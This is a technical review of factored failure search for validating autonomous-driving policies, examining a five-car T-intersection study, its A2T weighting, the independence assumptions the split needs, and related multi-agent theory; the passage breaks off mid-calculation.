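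The safety figure is less precise than the times suggest. A policy with a true collision rate of 0.3% would have about a 5% chance of completing 1,000 simulations without a collision. Picking the fastest of many trained versions also favours lucky ones. The researchers give no guarantee that training converges. They warn that the correction could settle on a poor solution and, because its starting values are random, may make the policy worse early in training.

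These results support learning a correction instead of the whole problem, at least on a limited budget. They are weaker evidence for doing so in failure search. A planner does well if it ranks the best action first, even when its values are inaccurate. A failure search draws disturbances in proportion to its values, so an error in the value of a low-ranked disturbance can still change which failures it finds.

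### Weighting the answers

The driving study, which reports failures in about 22% of its five-car runs, used attend, adapt and transfer (A2T). Rajendran, Khapra and colleagues (2015) designed this method for agents that have solutions to several related tasks and face a new one. An attention network gives each old solution a weight that depends on the current state. It also weights a base network that learns the new task from scratch, so the agent can rely on that network where the old solutions are useless or harmful.

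In one test, they trained two players of the video game Pong, one with the upper part of its side of the screen blacked out and the other with the lower part. Alone, the players averaged 9.2 and 8 points, on a scale from −21 to 21. An attention network that combined them reached 17.2 after 250,000 frames of training, giving more weight to whichever player could see the ball.

In the driving study, Corso and colleagues replace the old solutions with the pair values. The estimate for the full scene is

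ṽ(s) = w₀(s) · v_base(s) + w₁(s) · v₁(s⁽¹⁾) + … + wₘ(s) · vₘ(s⁽ᵐ⁾),

where the weights are positive and add up to 1. The base network has two hidden layers of 32 units, and its last step squeezes the output into the range between 0 and 1. The attention network has one hidden layer of 32 units and ends in a softmax, a function that turns any list of numbers into positive weights with a total of 1. If the input is the four variables for each of the five cars, the two networks together have about 2,600 adjustable parameters, while the four pair tables hold 3.24 million entries.

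Because ṽ is an average of probabilities, it is a valid probability. It stays above zero wherever the base value does, even if every vᵢ is 0.

### Training the weights

Training repeats four steps, and only the base and attention networks change.

In each rollout, the tester runs the full scene and draws disturbances by the usual rule, with the current ṽ in place of v. As ṽ improves, more rollouts end in failure.

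Each visited state gets a return, G. If the run ended safely, G is 0. If the run failed, G is the weight that corrects failure estimates, applied only to the part of the run from that state onwards. This weight is the ordinary probability of that part divided by its probability under the search. The average of G for a state s is therefore the true v(s).

In the earlier example of a car closing a gap, when the gap is 1 and two steps are left, the car can close at once (probability 0.1) or hold and then close (0.09), so v is 0.19. An exact search chooses these two continuations with probabilities 0.526 and 0.474, and both give a return of 0.19. Suppose that a poor estimate makes the search choose "hold, close" only 1% of the time. The usual return is then 0.1 / 0.99, or about 0.10, and about once in a hundred runs it is 0.09 / 0.01 = 9. The average is still 0.19, but a batch of 20 runs will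 most likely contain no 9 and average about 0.10.

The squared-error loss is the average of (G − ṽ(s))² over the visited states. The average return from a state minimises the expected loss there, so ṽ approaches v with enough data and a flexible enough network.

However, squared error measures absolute differences, while the search depends on ratios. Estimating 0.35 where the truth is 0.30 gives a squared error 2,500 times as large as estimating 0.002 where the truth is 0.001. The second error matters more to the search, because it doubles the weight of every disturbance leading to that state. Training therefore mainly improves the estimates for states that are already dangerous, and does less to improve those for the early states where a run first turns towards a failure.

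The tester moves the parameters a small step in the direction that reduces the cost, then runs new rollouts with the updated ṽ. If ṽ is much too low in some region, the search rarely goes there, so the networks get few returns that could correct it.

### The ceiling on a weighted average

A weighted average with positive weights that add up to 1 cannot exceed its largest component:

ṽ(s) ≤ max(v_base, v₁, …, vₘ).

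With v₁ = 0.3 and v₂ = 0.1, no weighting of the pair values gives more than 0.3. If the two failures are independent and the true value is 0.37, only v_base can raise the estimate to 0.37, and it must be at least 0.37 itself. With the remaining weight on v₁, a base value of 0.5 needs a weight of 0.35, and a base value of 0.4 needs a weight of 0.7. Likewise, if the ego's reaction to one car makes the whole scene safer than either pair, only the base network can bring the estimate below 0.1.

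This limit follows from the formula, and the driving study does not discuss it. The formula suited its original purpose in the Pong test, where one player was the better guide at any moment and the task was to pick that player. Risks from several actors accumulate, so choosing the most relevant pair is not enough. If four independent actors each pose a risk of 0.3, the true combined risk is 0.76, and the base network has to supply everything above 0.3.

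The driving study's training method may make that harder for the base network. It applies a single loss to the combined estimate, so the base network's share of each update is proportional to its weight. At a weight of 0.01, it receives 1% of the signal it would get on its own. If the base network starts out poor, its weight can fall, and then it has little chance to improve. Rajendran and colleagues avoided this by giving the base network its own loss, as though it alone had chosen the actions. In their tests, it gradually learned to copy the useful old solutions and could improve on them.

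A tester could also raise the upper bound on the average by adding the independent estimate, 1 − (1 − v₁)(1 − v₂)…(1 − vₘ), as another component. The average could then reach 0.37 in the two-actor case without relying on the base network. This suggestion follows from the bound, but the driving study did not test it.

Corso and colleagues hope to read the causes of failures from the attention weights in future work, but the weights may not be unique enough for that. If v₁ = 0.3, v₂ = 0.1 and v_base = 0.2, the total is 0.2 whether the weight is split equally between the two cars or placed entirely on the base network. Training on the total cannot distinguish these cases, although only the first points to the cars as causes.

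## How well has factored search worked in experiments?

Almost all the direct evidence comes from one simulated T-intersection, where Corso and colleagues ran their search with one other car and then with four. In both scenes, the ego makes an unprotected left turn, meaning it has no green arrow to stop the traffic it must cross.

Every car follows the same rules. A car on the through-road has priority over one turning onto it, and a car turning right has priority over one turning left. When the ego lacks priority, it uses the other cars' current speeds and turn signals to calculate when each will enter and leave the intersection. If another car would still be in the intersection when the ego finished crossing, the ego brakes as though a car were stopped at the entrance.

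This calculation is reliable only if the other cars hold their speed and signal accurately, but the study's seven disturbances include speed changes and misleading signals. A medium speedup or slowdown changes a car's acceleration by 1.5 m/s² for one time step, half as much as a major one.

In a typical safe run with one other car, the ego correctly calculates that it can cross first, and does so. In the collision the study illustrates, the other car accelerates early and reaches the ego after 1.8 seconds, or ten steps. With four other cars, the ego normally waits for all of them to pass before turning.

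### The results

The study compares its guided search with Monte Carlo simulation, uniform sampling (where all seven options are equally likely), and the cross-entropy method. The cross-entropy method repeatedly draws a batch of runs, keeps those that failed or came closest to failing, and shifts its sampling distribution towards the disturbances in those runs. The guided search uses only dynamic programming when there are two cars, and uses A2T to combine pair tables when there are five.

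| Search | Failures per run, two cars | Failures per run, five cars | Log-likelihood, two cars | Log-likelihood, five cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 0.008 | 0.0011 | −0.311 | −0.437 |
| Uniform sampling | 0.050 | 0.033 | −5.291 | −7.374 |
| Cross-entropy method | 0.009 | 0.0027 | −0.452 | −0.436 |
| Guided search | 0.167 | 0.222 | −0.656 | −0.947 |

With five cars, the guided search found about 200 times as many failures per run as Monte Carlo simulation, but less than seven times as many as uniform sampling. With two cars, it found about 21 times as many as Monte Carlo simulation and about three times as many as uniform sampling.

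According to the paper, each failure rate comes from 1,000 rollouts. Monte Carlo's rate of 0.0011 for five cars can't come from a single batch of that size, because it would mean 1.1 failures. The published margins of error suggest about 10,000 rollouts, in which Monte Carlo would have found around 11 failures and the guided search around 2,200. Because 11 failures are too few to give a precise rate, one standard error either way puts the gain over Monte Carlo anywhere from 160-fold to 280-fold.

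### How plausible were the crashes?

The log-likelihood is the logarithm of the disturbances' probability in ordinary traffic, averaged over 100 failures. The closer it is to zero, the more ordinary the traffic that led to the crashes. If a search finds many crashes but their log-likelihood is very low, most of them are very unlikely to happen on a real road.

The paper doesn't specify whether the figures are totals for a run or averages per step. They look like averages per step, because the logarithms of the seven disturbance probabilities average −5.27, almost exactly the two-car figure for uniform sampling. On this scale, a step without a disturbance scores −0.02, and an 11-step run with one major speedup averages −0.65. The guided search's two-car crashes, at −0.656, therefore correspond to about one rare event each, whereas under uniform sampling a car does something unusual at six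 steps out of seven.

The Monte Carlo row also gives a standard for judging accuracy. Monte Carlo draws each run with its ordinary probability, so the runs that fail are true samples from the failure distribution. An exact guided search should therefore produce crashes with the same average log-likelihood, given the same starting positions. With five cars, the guided search's average is lower by 0.51 per step. Over a 19-step run, that makes its typical crash roughly ten thousand times less probable than a typical Monte Carlo crash, though the margins of error are wide enough to change that factor greatly.

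Some of this gap may come from the starting positions rather than a flaw in the search. The two-car runs start from a range of positions, and a guided search will cause crashes from positions where Monte Carlo runs almost never crash. Those crashes are less likely even when the search works perfectly. Still, the five-car search probably favours implausible crashes more than it should.

### Where does the gain come from?

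Corso and colleagues report an increase of one to two orders of magnitude over "importance sampling baselines". That range fits the comparison with the cross-entropy method, which the guided search beat 19-fold with two cars and 82-fold with five, but not the comparison with uniform sampling, the other such baseline. Uniform sampling is a weak baseline on plausibility, and the cross-entropy method may be weak for a different reason. The paper describes it as a single optimised distribution over disturbances. If that distribution ignores the state of the scene, it can't time a speedup to the moment when the ego pulls out.

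In that case, much of the advantage comes from using the state rather than from splitting the scene. The two-car experiment also suggests this, because the guided search beat the cross-entropy method by a wide margin even though there was only one pair and so nothing to split. Measuring what the split contributes would have required a five-car search that used the state but not the pair tables.

The A2T network includes a base network that learns the full scene from scratch, but the study doesn't report how that base network performs alone. It also doesn't test a plain sum or maximum of the pair values without training. The 22% failure rate could therefore be due mostly to the tables, the training, or the combination of the two.

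The search did better with five cars than with two, with a failure rate of 0.222 compared with 0.167, even though the larger scene was supposed to be harder. With an exact v, nearly every run in either scene would fail, so both rates mainly reflect errors in the estimate of v. The two-car search relied on a coarse grid and never learned from rollouts, whereas the five-car search had a network that could make up for some of the grid's errors. The starting positions also differed. The higher rate with five cars is therefore not evidence that splitting a scene improves accuracy.

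*Algorithms for black-box safety validation*, Corso's thesis, comes closest to the missing comparison. Its abstract reports that solving the subproblems independently and combining the solutions performed better than learning from scratch. This supports the idea that pair solutions give the search a useful start, but the abstract doesn't give the size of the improvement, so a tester can't work out from it how many rollouts they would save. The comparison may also come from a setting much simpler than traffic, because the thesis tests multi-agent validation on a grid world with several adversaries as well as on the T-intersection.

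### What the failure rate leaves out

The failure rate counts only the runs made after the preparation. Filling four pair tables on the published grid takes about 22.7 million one-step simulations, even if the tester stores the results for later sweeps to reuse. The safe five-car run in the paper lasts at least 39 steps, so 22.7 million steps would be enough for about 580,000 ordinary runs. In that many runs, Monte Carlo would find about 640 failures and uniform sampling about 19,000.

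This comparison makes the tables look somewhat worse than they are, because simulating two cars should take less compute than simulating five. The tables are also reusable, because once the tester has v, the search can look for failures from any starting position. This makes the computation easier to justify for a long testing campaign than for a single test. But the tables apply to only one version of the ego, so the tester has to fill them again if the ego's driving policy changes.

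Training the A2T network also takes rollouts, and the paper doesn't report how many. If it took 100,000, the guided search would then need about 17,500 more to overtake uniform sampling that had been used throughout, ignoring any crashes found during training. The crashes from the guided search would still be far more plausible.

A more serious omission is that neither measure captures the variety of failures, even though Corso and colleagues set out to sample the whole failure distribution. Their simulator is deterministic, so a tester who had found one likely crash could replay the same disturbances from the same start and get a failure rate of 100% and a high log-likelihood. The roughly 2,200 five-car crashes may include hundreds of different kinds or just a few.

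One check would be to estimate the overall failure probability from the guided runs and compare it with the Monte Carlo rate. An estimate well below 0.0011 would suggest that the search was missing common failures. The authors left that estimate to future work.

The study also doesn't report how many of the crashes needed more than one actor. In the five-car failure it illustrates, only one car gives a misleading turn signal, so a search of just that car and the ego might have found much the same crash. The other cars may have mattered by delaying the ego until that moment, but one picture isn't enough to tell.

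### Later uses

Nobody appears to have published a replication of the five-car experiment, but other work has used parts of the method. *Transfer Learning for Efficient Iterative Safety Validation* (Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) also uses A2T, to combine what a tester learned from earlier versions of a system. In one test, a simulated car with a blind spot approaches a pedestrian at a crosswalk. The blind spot shrinks from 30° to 6° over ten versions, and the search for failures of each version can draw on the solutions for earlier ones.

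Reusing old solutions can reportedly improve the search both before and after training and reduce the training it needs. However, the experiment had only one pedestrian, so it did not test splitting the search by actor.

They found that plain A2T could perform poorly when the systems behaved very differently, so they added a learned linear transformation before and after each old solution. The first remaps the current state, and the second rescales the answer. A pair table has a similar problem when the ego drives differently in traffic than it does with one other car. Rescaling could also raise the estimate above the largest pair value, which a weighted average can't do. This paper doesn't try applying the transformations to pair tables, though that would be a natural next experiment.

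*Offline Nash Solvers Meet Online Tree Search in Multi-Agent Games on Graphs* (2026) applies a related idea to game-playing. It divides a contest between two teams into small games, such as one against one and two against one. It computes the value of each small game in advance, adds up the values for every possible division, and picks the division with the highest total. Each agent belongs to exactly one small game, whereas in factored search the ego belongs to every pair, so adding pair values can count the same ego manoeuvre several times in ways that don't fit together. The result is therefore encouraging for precomputed pieces in general but gives little evidence about whether they find failures.

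### Searches that don't split the scene

In a blog post reviewing methods for black-box safety validation, the Stanford AI Lab predicted that the hardest problems would require hybrid approaches like the driving study's. Researchers in the field have since made considerable progress without splitting up the search.

*A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (Corso, Kim and colleagues, 2022) trains a proposal distribution that depends on the state, using algorithms similar to standard reinforcement learning. It reports better accuracy than several baselines on a control task. Delecki and colleagues later compared their own neural-network search with three baselines: the policy-gradient version of this method, Monte Carlo simulation, and a cross-entropy method that ignores the state.

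The researchers tested four systems whose failure probabilities ranged from about 2 to 7 in 100,000. Each method had ten trials of 50,000 runs. They used 10 million Monte Carlo runs to estimate the true failure probability. The errors below are average absolute errors, as a share of that estimate.

| System | State variables | Disturbance values per step | Steps | Error, neural-network search | Error, best baseline |
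|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 1 | 20 | 6% | 47% |
| Car at a crosswalk | 8 | 5 | 100 | 9% | 22% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 12 | 1 | 40 | 18% | 26% |
| F-16 ground avoidance | 13 | 6 | 200 | 9% | 74% |

The F-16 result is the most impressive because a single run involves 1,200 disturbance values, which are errors in the aircraft's measured orientation and rotation. The trained search learned to increase the error in the measured roll angle just before the controller pulled up, which delayed the manoeuvre and caused more crashes. On the same system, the policy-gradient baseline had an average error of 94%, so the improvement over the earlier undivided search was large.

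The pendulum experiment shows why a tester should check the variety of failures as well as the failure rate. A pendulum can fall left or right, but the cross-entropy method learned to push it only one way. The method's estimate of the failure probability was 54% too low, about what one would expect from missing one of two similar kinds of failure. A tester who looked only at the failing runs would have had no reason to suspect that the estimate was wrong.

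These experiments don't show that an undivided search can replace a factored one in traffic. The pendulum and the F-16 have no other actors, the crosswalk has one pedestrian, and the aircraft test has one intruder. The F-16 has about as many variables as the five-car scene, which has 20 state variables, but having several actors creates a different difficulty. If either of two cars would cause a crash by speeding up, the search should sometimes disturb the first and sometimes the second. Delecki and colleagues use a single bell-shaped distribution in each state, and its most likely choice could be to speed up both cars by half as much, which may not cause a crash.

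A mixture of several bell curves can represent such alternatives. *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (2025) uses mixtures in which each component varies mainly along a few directions, which keeps the number of parameters manageable. With two cars, one component could cover the first car's speedups and another could cover the second car's speedups. The search would then get some of the benefit of a split without anyone having to decide in advance which actors belong together.

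*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimator with an error bound that holds at a chosen confidence level after a finite number of runs. The driving study has no such bound, and its search would need one before a tester could use the crashes to estimate a defensible failure rate.

The newest undivided search looks for rare behaviour in language models that act as agents. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, create the proposal by slightly changing the weights of the model under test, so the altered copy chooses each action based on everything before it. They tested models of about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters on more than 300 events, some with a probability of one in a billion, and had an independent estimate of each event's probability to check against. However, the randomness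 in their tests comes from the agent's own actions, whereas someone testing a car in traffic has to search through the actions of everyone else.

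## What must be independent for the split to be valid?

A pair table gives the chance of a collision in a scene with one other car. It can be used correctly in a scene with four other cars only if those cars are independent of one another in several respects. Bouton and colleagues acknowledge that decomposition relies on "strong assumptions of independence", and Corso and colleagues trained their weights to make up for errors "due to multi-agent interactions". A tester needs to know more precisely what to check.

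Let e be the ego's state, s₁, …, sₘ the actors' states and π the ego's policy. The split then relies on four assumptions:

- Independent disturbances: p(x | s) = p₁(x₁ | s) × … × pₘ(xₘ | s). Once the state is known, one actor's disturbance gives no information about another's.
- Separate motion: sᵢ′ = gᵢ(e, sᵢ, xᵢ). An actor may respond to the ego, but no other actor affects its next state or its disturbance probabilities.
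- Pairwise reactions: π(e, s₁, …, sₘ) = π(e, sᵢ) for every actor i. The ego treats each actor as it would if the others were absent.
- Pairwise failure: the scene is in a failure state exactly when at least one pair is.

This list, the formula that follows from it and the counterexamples below are derived from the driving study's definitions, but the study does not report them.

### Independent disturbances

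In the driving study, each car has a 1-in-1,000 chance of a major slowdown at each step. If the disturbances are independent, two given cars both brake hard in the same step about once in a million steps. If road hazards instead make the second car brake hard in half the cases where the first one does, both brake hard together once in 2,000 steps. That is 500 times as often, although neither car brakes hard more often overall. Each pair table uses only one car's disturbance probabilities, so the tables are identical in both cases and a tester can't detect the dependence from them.

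The study's one-actor rule also makes the disturbances dependent. If the four cars' disturbances were independent, two or more cars would be disturbed together in about 0.33% of steps. The rule excludes every run with at least one such step, which would be about 6% of 19-step runs.

A tester can check the assumption on recorded traffic by measuring how often two cars' disturbances coincide in similar states and comparing that frequency with the product of their separate frequencies. With the study's probabilities, two given cars should both have some disturbance in the same step about once every five minutes, but two major slowdowns should coincide only once in 50 hours. The test therefore needs much more recorded traffic for the rare disturbances that matter most in a failure search.

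Philion, Peng and Fidler (2023), in *Trajeglish*, measured this kind of dependence in real traffic. They trained a model on the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a large collection of recorded driving scenes. At each time step, the model chose the road users' moves one after another, taking into account the moves already chosen in that step. A second version used everyone's moves from earlier steps but none from the current step, so it treated simultaneous moves as independent given the past.

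Accounting for simultaneous moves brought the collision rate among simulated vehicles significantly closer to the rate in the recordings. The benefit was clearest when the simulation began from a single recorded time step. Knowing the others' current moves always helped to predict a road user's next move, but it helped much less once the model had more than four time steps of history. Recent history probably contains most of the same information. For example, if two cars are braking for the same obstacle, their recent history will already include both slowing down.

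The driving study's state is a single snapshot with no history. The snapshot includes speeds and turn signals, which should remove some of the dependence, but the study is still closer to the setting where simultaneous moves mattered most.

Philion and colleagues suggest several reasons why simultaneous moves may be dependent. Recordings consist of separate snapshots, so anything that happens between two of them can look like coordination. Most recordings also leave out eye contact, turn signals and whatever happened before the recording began. They consider these effects weak in general, but say that the effects may produce rare behaviour that a model cannot reproduce if it treats simultaneous moves as independent. A failure search looks for rare behaviour, so it is not very reassuring that the dependence is weak on average. Their measurements also cover ordinary driving, and dependence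 between extreme manoeuvres could be stronger or weaker.

### Separate motion

The cars in the driving study affect one another's motion because they slow down for the car ahead and give way at the junction.

Suppose a slower car ahead holds an actor to 20 m/s, so the actor covers 60 metres in three seconds. If the tester removes the slower car to build the pair table, and the actor accelerates at 2 m/s², it covers 69 metres in the same time. The table then gives the collision risk for a car that reaches the junction too early. It could overstate or understate the actual risk, because an early arrival may cause a collision or avoid one.

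A black-box tester can check for this by replaying the ego along a fixed path and running the scene twice from the same state, disturbing actor j in only one of the runs. If the simulator is deterministic and actor i moves differently in the two runs, actor j must have affected it, directly or through another actor. Without the fixed path, actor i might be responding to the ego's response to actor j. With four actors, there are 12 ordered pairs to test, each from many starting states.

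Recorded traffic shows the same kind of influence. In another *Trajeglish* experiment, a model controlled one vehicle while all the other road users followed their recorded paths. Models that took the other road users into account kept the vehicle closer to its own recorded path, because the others' movements contained information about where the vehicle had gone.

### Pairwise reactions

With two or more actors, this assumption holds exactly only if the ego doesn't react to any of them. Suppose there are two actors and every combination of their states can occur. The assumption requires the ego's action to equal both π(e, s₁) and π(e, s₂). The first doesn't change when actor 2 moves, and the second doesn't change when actor 1 moves, so the ego's action can't depend on either actor.

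The split can still be approximately valid if only one actor matters at a time. In the driving study, the ego brakes at the junction as soon as it finds one car that conflicts with its turn, so in the full scene it behaves as it would in the most restrictive pair. If it would go in one pair and wait in another, it waits, and the first pair's table no longer describes what happens.

The same rule also identifies states where the assumption is harmless. A car that would reach the junction only after the ego has finished crossing does not affect the ego's decision. If the crossing takes three seconds, this applies to a car approaching at 29 m/s from more than 87 metres away. When all but one of the other cars are that far away, the ego behaves at that step as it would if only the remaining car were present.

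Testing this assumption requires only the ego's output. The tester places the ego in a full scene, records its acceleration, then removes all the actors but one and records the acceleration again. The share of states where the two accelerations differ shows how often the assumption fails. The states are best taken from the guided runs, because an ego that rarely has to deal with two cars at once in ordinary traffic may have to do so constantly during a failure search.

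### Pairwise failure

In the driving study, every collision between the ego and another car is also a failure state of that pair, so the assumption holds by definition.

Other definitions of failure can break the assumption. If the test also counts crashes between two other cars that swerve to avoid the ego, no pair of the ego and one actor contains both of those cars. The assumption also breaks if the test counts runs where the ego is boxed in and fails to cross within 30 seconds, since the ego could have driven away from any one of the cars alone. Testers can therefore check the assumption mainly by reading the failure definition. A tester who isn't sure can take the final state of each failing run, keep only the ego and one actor, and check whether the result still counts as a failure for at least one choice of actor.

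The assumption concerns only the final state, so a collision between the ego vehicle and car 2 is a pairwise failure even if it happened because the ego braked for car 1.

### A case where the answer is exact

Suppose that the ego follows a fixed path whatever the actors do. A train that can't stop in time comes close to this, as does a car that is already halfway across a junction. If the disturbances are independent, the actors move separately and every failure is pairwise, then

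v = 1 − (1 − v₁)(1 − v₂) … (1 − vₘ).

The proof has three steps.

1. The actors' paths are independent. The probability of all the disturbances in a run is a product over time steps and, because the disturbances are independent, over the actors at each step. The ego's position at every step is known in advance and the actors move separately, so each factor depends only on one actor's own state and the time. Grouping the factors by actor gives P₁(path 1) × … × Pₘ(path m).

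2. The pair values are correct in the full scene. Let Fᵢ be the event that actor i's path meets the ego's before the scheduled end of the run. Removing the other actors changes neither path, so the probability of Fᵢ is vᵢ. A collision with another car might stop the run before actor i arrives, but the scene has then already failed, so the proof can let actor i continue as if nothing had happened.

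3. The scene is safe only if none of these events happens. Because the paths are independent, the probability of that is (1 − v₁)(1 − v₂) … (1 − vₘ). Subtracting it from 1 gives v.

If only the independence of the disturbances fails, the second step still holds. The pair values remain correct, and v lies between the largest vᵢ and the sum of all the vᵢ. A tester who is unsure whether the disturbances are independent can therefore still bound v, provided that the ego doesn't react.

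### What a reacting ego changes

Neither the formula nor the bounds are reliable when the ego reacts, even if the disturbances are independent, the actors move separately and every failure is pairwise. Two invented scenes show this.

In the first scene, the ego has time to turn in front of car 2 if it doesn't slow down. In 10% of runs, car 1 suddenly speeds up. The ego brakes for it and stops in the path of car 2, which is too close to avoid a collision. When the ego is paired with only car 1, it brakes and nothing hits it. When it is paired with only car 2, it has no reason to brake and gets across safely.

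In the second scene, car 1 always approaches at a distance that makes the ego wait. When car 2 is the only other car, the ego pulls out, and in 30% of runs car 2 speeds up and hits it. In the full scene, the ego is still waiting for car 1 when car 2 goes past.

| Scene | v₁ | v₂ | Product formula | Largest vᵢ | Sum of vᵢ | True v |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ego stops for car 1 in front of car 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
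| Ego waits for car 1 while car 2 passes | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |

In the first scene, the true value is above the sum, which should have been an upper bound. In the second, it is below the largest pair value, which should have been a lower bound. The usual bounds apply to events in the same experiment, but each pair table comes from a different experiment with the other cars removed.

Let uᵢ be the chance that a run of the full scene ends in a collision with actor i. Each run stops at its first collision so, leaving aside simultaneous collisions,

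v = u₁ + u₂ + … + uₘ.

The sum would therefore be exact if the tester had the right values. When a tester adds pair values instead, the error is the total of the differences vᵢ − uᵢ. In the first scene, for example, v₂ is 0 but u₂ is 0.1.

This suggests a single test for all four assumptions. The tester raises the disturbance probabilities until failures are common, recomputes the pair values for those probabilities, and counts the collisions with each car in ordinary rollouts of the full scene. If vᵢ is 0.05, 1,000 rollouts measure uᵢ with a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points. It is normal for uᵢ to be slightly below vᵢ, because a collision with another car can end a run first, but a large difference in either direction means that an assumption has failed, though the test doesn't identify which one. Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement, because raising the probabilities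 changes the traffic. The driving study gives only an overall failure rate for each search, so we can't use its results for this comparison.

### Agents that never affect one another

Research on teams of agents has produced formal conditions for splitting up a problem. In a decentralised Markov decision process, several agents share a goal, but each may observe only part of the world. *Solving Transition Independent Decentralized Markov Decision Processes* (Becker, Zilberstein and colleagues, 2004) calls such a problem transition independent if each agent's next state depends only on its own previous state, its own action and external features, such as weather or time, that the agents can't affect. *Scaling Up Decentralized MDPs Through Heuristic Search* (2012) uses a version without external features, in which the probability of the next state is a product of one term per agent.

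A complete split requires more than transition independence. Each agent must also fully observe its own part of the world and observe nothing of the others' parts, and a higher reward for one agent must always mean a higher total reward. When all these conditions hold, the problem becomes one ordinary Markov decision process per agent.

The paper's example is a pair of Mars rovers whose movements are independent but whose rewards are not. If both rovers photograph the same site, the second photograph adds little reward. A failure search has similar redundancy, because a run in which two cars would each have hit the ego counts as only one failure.

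An ego on a fixed path counts as an external feature, since the actors may respond to it but can't change it. If the ego reacts to the actors, they can affect one another through it.

Random external features also need care. Suppose it rains in 10% of runs, and each of two cars has a pair value of 0.2 in rain and 0.01 in dry weather. Putting the average pair value, 0.029, into the product formula gives a failure probability of 5.7%. Applying the formula separately to each kind of weather and then averaging gives the correct figure, 5.4%. The error in the failure probability is small, but the chance that both cars would hit the ego is 0.41%, nearly five times the 0.08% calculated from the average pair value. Including the weather in the state solves the problem but makes the table larger.

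Becker and colleagues note that independence is sometimes only an approximation. In their example of reconnaissance drones, one square of the map is a mile of airspace, so several drones can occupy it without interfering with one another. The same approximation fails in a collision search, because two vehicles in the same square may or may not have hit each other.

A black-box tester can look for violations of transition independence by changing one agent's state and checking whether the other agents' next states change. In a deterministic simulator, any such change disproves independence. Finding no change in a sample of states doesn't prove independence, since the agents may interact only in states the tester didn't try.

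### Local models with a memory of the rest

In *A Sufficient Statistic for Influence in Structured Multiagent Environments* (2019), Oliehoek, Witwicki and Kaelbling consider agents that do affect one another. They describe influence-based abstraction, which keeps a small local model for one agent and replaces everything outside it with a probability distribution over the outside variables that directly affect the local ones. They prove that if the other agents' policies are fixed, the agent can plan with this smaller model without any loss.

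To predict those outside variables, the local model may need to store part of its own history. It must store enough that the rest of the history adds no information about the outside variables. In one of the paper's examples, a satellite may send a route plan to a Mars rover. The rover's model only has to record whether and when a plan has arrived.

A pair in the driving study could need this kind of memory. If the ego has been waiting at the junction and actor i isn't in the way, some other car is probably holding it up and may continue to do so. The current state of the pair doesn't show how long the ego has waited. Recording up to 19 steps of waiting would increase the pair table from 810,000 entries to 16.2 million. Recording whether the ego braked at each of the 19 steps would instead increase it to about 425 billion.

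Done correctly, this would make each pair value vᵢ equal to the full-scene value uᵢ at the start of a run, so the sum would be the exact failure probability. It would not guide the search exactly at later steps, because each local model averages over what the other cars might be doing, while the search has access to their actual positions. Both points are derived here, since the paper doesn't discuss failure search.

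When several local variables depend on the outside world, each influence can have its own distribution only if the outside causes do not overlap and are independent given the remembered history. Traffic often fails this condition. A car that drives in front of actor i can slow it down and also keep the ego waiting, so the two effects have to be modelled together.

Oliehoek and colleagues assume that the model is known in advance, including which variables affect which, and they warn that computing the influence is hard in general. A black-box tester doesn't have this information, but can check from rollouts whether another car's state helps to predict the ego's next move once the pair's history is known. If it does, the pair needs an influence term. If it doesn't, that result covers only the kinds of traffic in the sample.

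### Influence that fades with distance

A third approach allows interactions but limits how far their effects reach. Qu, Wierman and Li (2019), in *Scalable Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Networked Systems*, arrange agents in a network where each agent's next state depends only on itself and its neighbours. Distance is the number of links between two agents. If two situations are identical within κ links of agent i, its expected future rewards in them differ by at most

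c · ρ^(κ+1),

where ρ is less than 1. An algorithm can then ignore distant agents and still have a known limit on its error. The theory also assumes that, given the current state and actions, the agents' next states are independent of one another, so it doesn't remove the need for independent disturbances.

The limit holds automatically when later rewards count for less. Suppose each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ. An effect travels at most one link per step, so a change more than κ links away takes at least κ + 1 steps to reach agent i, and the rewards it affects are multiplied by at most γ^(κ+1). This gives ρ = γ and c = r̄ / (1 − γ), where r̄ is the largest reward per step. *Scalable spectral representations for multi-agent reinforcement learning in network MDPs* (2024) includes a proof for agents whose actions depend on their neighbours' states, as drivers' actions do.

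The resulting bound can be loose. With r̄ = 1 and γ = 0.9, the largest possible value is 10, and ignoring everything beyond the immediate neighbours could cause an error of up to 8.1. Even a radius of 20 links only reduces the bound to 1.1. The bound is tighter if each agent's state soon becomes almost independent of its starting state.

A failure probability isn't discounted, since a collision at step 30 counts as much as one at step 3. The automatic guarantee disappears as γ approaches 1. A short run still strictly limits how far an effect can travel, to at most 19 links in 19 steps. That could help on a long road where each driver reacts only to the nearest cars. It doesn't help at the T-intersection, because the ego checks every car and so all four are its immediate neighbours.

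Qu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Networked Systems with Average Reward*, study a case without discounting, which is closer to failure search. They show that influence does not always fade in this case and give a condition under which it does. For each agent A, the tester finds how much a change in the current state of each agent, including A itself, can alter the probabilities of A's next state, on a scale from 0 to 1. The condition is that these numbers add up to less than 1 for every agent A.

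A moving car can't meet that condition. A car at 10 metres and one at 100 metres have no possible next positions in common, so a car's effect on itself is already 1. This follows from the definition and doesn't depend on how the other cars drive. Because the condition is sufficient but not necessary, influence between cars may still fade, though this theorem can't guarantee it.

For other kinds of system, a black-box tester could estimate the numbers by changing one agent's state and repeating a single step many times. But the condition concerns the largest change over all states, and a sample may miss the state where it occurs. Sampling can therefore provide strong evidence that the condition fails, but it can't establish that it holds.

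## Which coordinated failures does factored search miss?

A coordinated failure requires particular behaviour from two or more actors, so disturbing only one actor can't produce it. The actors don't have to coordinate on purpose. For example, two drivers might happen to change lanes towards the same car in the same second.

Factored search can miss a coordinated failure by excluding it or by under-sampling it. An excluded failure has probability zero under the search, so no number of runs will find it. An under-sampled failure has a probability above zero, so more computing time helps, but the probability is so small that the tester runs out of time before finding it. The driving study doesn't include counts of either kind, so the calculations below start from its published probabilities or from small invented scenes.

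### One actor per step

Corso and colleagues deliberately excluded failures that need disturbances to two cars in the same step. Their one-actor rule gives these failures probability zero.

If the four cars' disturbances were independent, how often would the rule matter? Each car has a 0.976 chance of no disturbance at a given step, so the chances for the whole scene are:

- no car disturbed: 0.976⁴ = 0.9074
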